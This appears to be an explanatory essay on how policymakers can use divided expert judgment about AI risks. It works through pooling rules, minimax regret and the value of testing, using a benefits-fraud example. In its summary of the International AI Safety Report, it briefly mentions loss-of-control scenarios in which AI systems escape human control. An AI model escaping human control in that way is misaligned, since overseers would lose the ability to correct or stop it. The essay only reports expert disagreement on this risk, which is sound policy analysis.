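In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University writes that when experts have very different ideas of how something works, it can be better to find out how much their disagreement affects the decision than to combine their judgments. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, similarly suggests that large differences may reveal schools of thought, and that it may be best to analyse their consequences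 separately. Morgan also warns against treating elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. The agency could test today's models on reworded claims before asking anyone to predict how next year's will do.

Supporters of combining reply that people consult several experts to get as much information as possible, as Clemen and Winkler (1999) put it, and that leaving the answers uncombined passes the hardest part of the work to someone less prepared for it. A decision also implies some weighting, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose the agency will prepare for automation only if the chance of a pass is above 50%. If the optimists' weight is *w*, the pooled probability is 5% + 75% × *w*, which is above 50% when *w* is above 60%. So if the agency prepares, it acts as if it gave the optimists more than 60% of the weight, and otherwise as if it gave them less.

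That reply is right about decisions whose threshold falls between the two camps' estimates, but many thresholds don't. If the agency needed a 90% chance of a pass, it would wait under either camp's estimate and wouldn't have to settle the weights. Even when the weights do matter, that doesn't mean the organiser should choose them. An organiser who delivers only "42.5%" has given the camps equal weight on the agency's behalf, and the official who reads it may never learn that there were two camps.

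Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a compromise in which the pooled opinion is a range, which for the agency would be 5% to 80%. This avoids inventing an opinion that nobody holds. But a panel whose answers were spread evenly from 5% to 80% would produce the same range, and the agency can't tell from the range alone whether the chance is above 50%.

### When to pool and when to report the camps

Before the panel answers, the organiser should write down what will count as a split. One workable test is that no answer falls in the middle third of the range and that the two groups give different kinds of reasons. The agency's panel meets the first condition, because nobody's answer is between 30% and 55%. With only ten experts, such a gap could be luck, which is why the reasons matter too. The organiser can then follow this rule:

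- **Pool** when the experts understand the question in the same way and their answers form a single cluster, even a wide one. Report the mean and the spread.
- **Report the camps separately**, with no pooled number, when they mean different things by the question. Do the same when they agree on its meaning but are split, and nobody needs a single figure.
- **Do both** when the experts agree on the question's meaning but are split, and someone needs a single figure to make a decision or to score the panel later. Put the camps first, state the weights behind the pooled figure, and say which weights would change the decision.

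"Does the model reason?" belongs under the second heading, and the chance of passing the audit under the third. The agency could report that chance this way: "Five experts give the model a 5% chance of passing because they expect unfamiliar wording to confuse it. Five give it 80% because they expect next year's models to handle such wording. Weighting the two groups equally gives a combined estimate of 42.5%. The estimate exceeds 50% only if the second group gets more than 60% of the weight."

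## Using divided expert judgment in a policy decision

Suppose a minister must decide whether to spend £35 million on better identity checks at the benefits agency. The agency asks its ten experts how likely it is that criminals using language models will steal £100 million from it by the end of 2028 if it keeps its present checks. Five sceptics say 5% and five worried experts say 80%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the loss will be either £100 million or nothing, and that the new checks would prevent all of it.

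The new checks are worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 35%. The mean of the ten answers is 42.5%, as in the audit example, so the expected loss is £42.5 million, which supports buying them. The geometric mean of the odds gives 31%, an expected loss of £31 million, which supports keeping the present checks. Both formulas have respectable defenders, so an organiser who reports only one result has in effect made the decision.

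### Comparing the two mistakes

The minister can instead estimate each option's expected loss if one camp's probability were correct. An option's regret is its expected loss minus that of the best available option.

| £ million | If the sceptics are right (5%) | If the worried experts are right (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of buying the new checks | 35 | 35 |
| Expected cost of keeping the present checks | 5 | 80 |
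| Regret from buying | 30 | 0 |
| Regret from not buying | 0 | 45 |

Buying unnecessarily would cost £30 million more than not buying, while failing to buy when the purchase was needed would cost £45 million more than buying. A minister who wants to minimise the largest possible regret should therefore buy.

This rule, called minimax regret, treats the two camps as equals in this example, even though it doesn't explicitly assign them weights. It favours buying the checks whenever they cost less than £42.5 million, the midpoint of the camps' expected losses. The answer would be the same with nine sceptics and one worried expert. That protects a well-informed minority from being outvoted, but it also lets one eccentric panelist decide the matter, so someone has to judge which views should count as a camp.

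The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If criminals might steal £1 billion, even the sceptics would expect a loss of £50 million, and both camps would favour buying. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, mostly drafted by language models under researchers' direction, notes that pointing to catastrophic losses can justify almost any spending on precautions, while the costs of acting too early are spread out and easy to overlook. AI specialists have no special knowledge of what fraud costs a benefits agency, so the agency should get that estimate from its own finance staff and auditors.

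### When a test is worth its price

Before buying anything, the agency could hire a team to spend six weeks using today's models to try to get 200 invented claimants past the existing checks. Suppose the test would identify the correct camp 80% of the time, and the minister initially thinks both camps are equally likely to be right.

After a worrying result, the worried camp deserves 80% of the weight. The chance of the loss is then 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 5%, or 65%, and the agency buys the checks for £35 million. After a reassuring result, the chance is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5%, or 20%, and the agency keeps its present checks, with an expected loss of £20 million. The two results are equally likely, so the expected cost with the test is £27.5 million, excluding the price of the test itself. Without the test, the agency's best option is to buy the checks for £35 million. The test is therefore worth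 running if it costs less than £7.5 million.

| How often the test points to the right camp | Most the agency should pay |
|---|---|
| 60% | nothing |
| 70% | £3.75 million |
| 80% | £7.5 million |
| 90% | £11.25 million |
| 100% | £15 million |

At 60%, the chance of the loss would still be 35% after a reassuring result, so the test would not change the agency's decision. Even a perfect test would be worthless if the new checks cost only £4 million, because both camps would then favour buying them.

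A minister who prefers the geometric mean of the odds should also want the test. That formula gives 31%, which is what the agency would get by giving the worried camp about 35% of the weight. With that weight, the agency would keep its present checks unless the test gave a worrying result, and the 80% test would be worth about £8.8 million. If the test costs £3 million, the minister can order it without first deciding which formula is right.

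However, some losses may occur while the agency waits for the result. Suppose a tenth of any loss would occur before the delayed checks came into use. After a worrying result, the agency would pay £35 million and still expect to lose £6.5 million, which reduces the value of the test from £7.5 million to £4.25 million. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN-convened Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (July 2026) warns that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. A two-year test might well cost more through delay than it could save.

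The 80% is a judgment, and the test measures today's models, not those of 2028. Still, a direct test adds information that another round of opinions may not, which is partly why the OECD moved from expert ratings to measurements. Each camp should say beforehand how likely it thinks each result is, which will show whether their disagreement depends on what the test measures.

### Belief and Plausibility

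In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) questions whether officials should rely on a single probability. "P(doom)" is informal shorthand for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Lohn argues that such a number mixes randomness with ignorance.

Lohn asks what you can say about the next roll of a die when you have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

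- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. You know of one star on six sides, so your Belief in a star is 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after removing the evidence against it. Only two sides are certainly blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6.
- **Probability** could reasonably be 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

An expert's view on whether a catastrophe will happen has three parts that add up to 100%: evidence for, evidence against, and ignorance. Lohn recommends that officials keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

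The answers could show what experts disagree about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk, the worried group put the probability of catastrophe at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could still have had the same Belief, or evidence for catastrophe, of 0.05%. The sceptics would have had 49.95% evidence against and 50% ignorance, and the worried group 0.15% evidence against and 99.8% ignorance. Each group's probability is its Belief divided by the sum of its evidence for and against. The groups would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. But this is only a mathematical possibility, and Lohn thinks the groups' actual arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed as well.

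#### Two experts at 15% and 20%

Suppose two independent experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. Lohn first treats the remaining 85% and 80% as evidence against it. Multiplying the experts' figures then assigns 3% (0.15 × 0.20) to agreement that the catastrophe will happen, 68% (0.85 × 0.80) to agreement that it won't, and the other 29% to conflict between the experts.

There are two common ways to handle the conflict. Yager's rule counts the 29% conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule drops the conflict and scales the remaining 71% up to 100%, so Belief becomes 3/71, or 4.2%. Plausibility is also 4.2% because no ignorance remains.

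The results change if the analyst instead treats the 85% and 80% as ignorance. They also change if the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable, and so keeps 30% of their evidence and counts the rest as ignorance.

| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The rest is evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
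| The rest is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |

The same two answers can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Lohn calls this variety an important shortcoming and acknowledges that the rules sometimes give paradoxical results. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes a tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor has ruled out.

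The method also makes the fraud decision harder. If the agency treats each camp as one expert with no ignorance, Yager's rule gives the loss a Belief of 4% and a Plausibility of 81%. The 35% threshold lies between them, so a minister who wants proof will keep the present checks, while a cautious minister will buy new ones. Dempster's rule gives 17%, which favours keeping the present checks, but it assumes that the camps have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which here gives 31%, the same as the geometric mean of the odds.

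The minister would therefore need another rule to turn Belief and Plausibility into a decision. These measures are also harder to score than probabilities, and experts have had less practice estimating them. But Lohn's extra questions add little work, and the answers would show the minister whether the sceptics' 5% is based on evidence that fraud is difficult or on a lack of evidence that it is easy.

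### Plural and conditional advice

The science policy scholar Andy Stirling argued in "Keep it complex", a 2010 essay in *Nature*, that experts should resist pressure to reduce uncertain evidence to a single recommendation. Stirling proposed "plural and conditional" advice, in which experts set out several reasonable interpretations and the assumptions, values or circumstances each depends on.

The advice to the agency might be to keep the present checks if fraud is limited mainly by how hard it is to open bank accounts in false names, and to buy the new checks if it is limited mainly by the time it takes to prepare convincing documents. The minister can then ask the police and the banks which obstacle is greater, because the AI experts may not be best placed to answer that.

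Reporting experts' disagreement lets officials pick the expert they like. A minister who doesn't want to spend £35 million can quote the sceptics, and one who wants to look tough on fraud can quote the worried experts. Combining the judgments into a single number doesn't remove this freedom, because someone who can choose between the mean and the geometric mean of the odds can also get either answer, and few people will notice. Stirling accepted that plural advice would not free experts from political pressure, but thought it would make its influence easier to see.

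The agency can also spell out the minister's choice. Buying the checks makes sense only if the worried camp deserves more than 40% of the weight, because 5% + 75% × 0.4 = 35%. A minister who declines to buy them should explain in writing why that camp deserves less, so that auditors can review the explanation in 2029.

### How official reports describe disagreement

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) aims to give governments a shared scientific account of the most capable AI systems. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations.

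In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues mostly describe disagreements in words. They write that economists "disagree on the magnitude of future impacts" on jobs. Some expect new jobs to offset losses, while others expect much lower employment and wages. They say AI progress before 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, but they don't say how likely each is. They illustrate the range with four OECD scenarios and also worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI capabilities.

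The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), similarly states that expert opinion "varies greatly" on the likelihood of loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems escape human control with no clear way to regain it. Some experts think it implausible, some think it likely, and some consider it a modest risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) also stated that expert opinion could offer guidance where research was limited but "cannot replace research".

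Officials can learn from this wording that experts disagree, and roughly about what. But a minister who read that "some experts expect large fraud losses, while others do not" wouldn't know whether the experts were split five to five or nine to one, or whether they put the chance of large losses at 20% or 80%. Readers also can't assume that every contributor endorses a given sentence. The writers took up reviewers' comments where they thought it appropriate, and the text carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. A shared text would be hard to produce without this arrangement, but the writers could still poll the contributors anonymously on the most disputed points and publish the counts.

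A yearly report on AI goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 and reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May 2026, METR had estimated that a new model could complete tasks that take a person about three hours, with an 80% success rate.

### Risk models without an agreed method

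Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models should do more than describe expert disagreement when they assess large-scale risks. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling methods but doesn't define them, and specialists haven't agreed on what they are.

Leaving the term undefined allows methods to improve without a change to the Code. But if one company ran a panel of nine experts and another built a statistical model from test results, both could say they had complied. A regulator would have trouble telling whether a difference between their estimates came from the AI systems or the methods.

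Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance to identify what the field still has to work out. (Lohn is one of the paper's authors, so it is not fully independent of the CSET brief.) On expert elicitation, the participants discussed three possible sources of estimates:

| Source | Main advantage | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in a field such as cybersecurity | Their estimates have the highest validity | Few of them also know enough about AI |
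| Superforecasters | They do about as well as specialists on some questions | They may lack the knowledge for very technical questions |
| Language models playing experts | They are cheap and always available | They may share the biases of the systems under assessment, and officials may not trust them |

Nobody has shown whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a model would help with a particular step of a cyberattack. Jackson and colleagues, like Granger Morgan, warn against using expert elicitation as a substitute for better tests.

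Jackson and colleagues also suggest building several risk models and comparing the results. Two models may disagree about the annual damage from an attack but rank the possible countermeasures in the same order, which may be all an official needs to know. The agency could ask each camp to rank several precautions as well as give a probability. Jackson and colleagues add that the evidence required depends on how it will be used. A rough estimate may be enough to decide which precaution to fund first, while setting a limit on acceptable risk may require deliberately cautious figures.

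### Preparing without settling the odds

An agency can sometimes prepare usefully for an event before experts agree how likely it is. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply a method from defence planning. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those ranked highest. In capability-based planning, they instead imagine many different crises and ask what they would need to be able to do in each.

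The British government's experience shows why it can help to prepare for more than one scenario. An influenza pandemic topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease. This left the country badly prepared for COVID-19, a similar threat that did spread that way.

Mengesha and colleagues consider four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control, dangerous concentrations of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each, they vary three features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, to get a wide range of scenarios. For each scenario, they judge whether a government capability would apply, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then rate how much the capability would help and what harm it might do to others.

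A government can apply different decision rules to the same expert ratings. It might favour capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, or only those that could stop a crisis. In a pilot, coordinating the right institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every rule. The exception was the rule that counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis, under which shutting down or restricting an AI system in use ranked first. If that pattern held up, governments could start on coordination before agreeing on the odds or how much risk to accept.

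The pilot is weak evidence for any particular ranking, as Mengesha and colleagues stress. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and did the ratings themselves. Their method also still involves some judgment about likelihood. If most of the scenarios are cyberattacks, capabilities against cyberattacks will rank higher. Something similar happened in the United States, where 12 of 15 official planning scenarios concerned terrorism. The ratings also don't show how much to spend or when.

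The same approach can help with the fraud decision. Suppose the agency could phone claimants whose bank details had recently changed. The calls would cost £1 million and prevent 30% of any loss. The sceptics would expect them to save £1.5 million and the worried experts £24 million, so both camps would support the calls.

| Expected cost, £ million | Sceptics right | Worried experts right | Largest regret |
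|---|---|---|---|
| Present checks only | 5 | 80 | 45 |
| Phone calls | 4.5 | 57 | 22 |
| New checks | 35 | 35 | 30.5 |

The calls have the smallest maximum regret and the lowest expected cost under both pooling formulas, about £31 million using the mean and £23 million using the geometric mean of the odds. The two formulas led to opposite recommendations only because the agency had considered just two options. The worried experts would still prefer the new checks, so the test remains useful.

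### A one-page report for the minister

A minister will probably read only one page, which needs enough detail to show what the experts disagree about and when to look at the question again. RAND's researchers suggest that security measures should respond to what AI systems have been shown to do, while help for workers can respond to changes in jobs and wages. They are wary of thresholds that set off a policy automatically, since experts may dispute what a new result means and the right response may depend on circumstances nobody foresaw. Reaching a threshold should therefore start a review without deciding its outcome.

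According to Jackson and colleagues, the workshop participants generally thought that risk models should be updated in response to new evidence, not only on a fixed schedule. Under the scheme in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), companies that report to a regulator must do both. They must send an update within 14 days if their argument that a system is safe no longer holds, and report every three months in any case.

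The agency's page might look like this, with invented details:

| | **AI-enabled benefit fraud: expert advice, 1 March 2027** |
|---|---|
| **Question** | "If the agency keeps its present identity checks, will criminals using language models steal £100 million or more from it by 31 December 2028?" The outside auditor will settle this by 30 June 2029, and will annul the question if the agency changes its checks. |
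| **Panel** | We invited 24 people and ten finished: four fraud investigators, three AI evaluators, two AI developers and one superforecaster. Two own shares in AI companies. A separate body reviewed our work. |
| **Spread** | Five answers of 5% and five of 80%, unchanged after discussion. Mean 42.5%; geometric mean of odds 31%. |
| **Sceptics' reasons** | Criminals still need bank accounts in false names, and banks are getting better at spotting them. Evidence against large losses: strong. |
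| **Worried experts' reasons** | Models can prepare thousands of convincing claims and answer follow-up calls. Evidence for large losses: moderate, mostly from private companies. |
| **Scores** | Ten of twelve calibration questions have answers. Performance weights did not reliably beat equal weights, so we used equal weights. |
| **What the decision depends on** | New checks cost £35 million. Compared with keeping the present checks, they are worth buying if the worried camp deserves more than 40% of the weight. Phone calls cost £1 million, and both camps support them. |
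| **Cruxes and dates** | 30 April 2027: results of a £3 million test with 200 invented claimants. Both camps expect to change their estimates if more than 40 get through. 30 September 2027: banks report how many false accounts they found. |
| **Review** | Within 14 days of a confirmed AI-assisted fraud above £1 million, or of a new model that doubles the success rate in a repeat of the test. Otherwise on 1 September 2027. |
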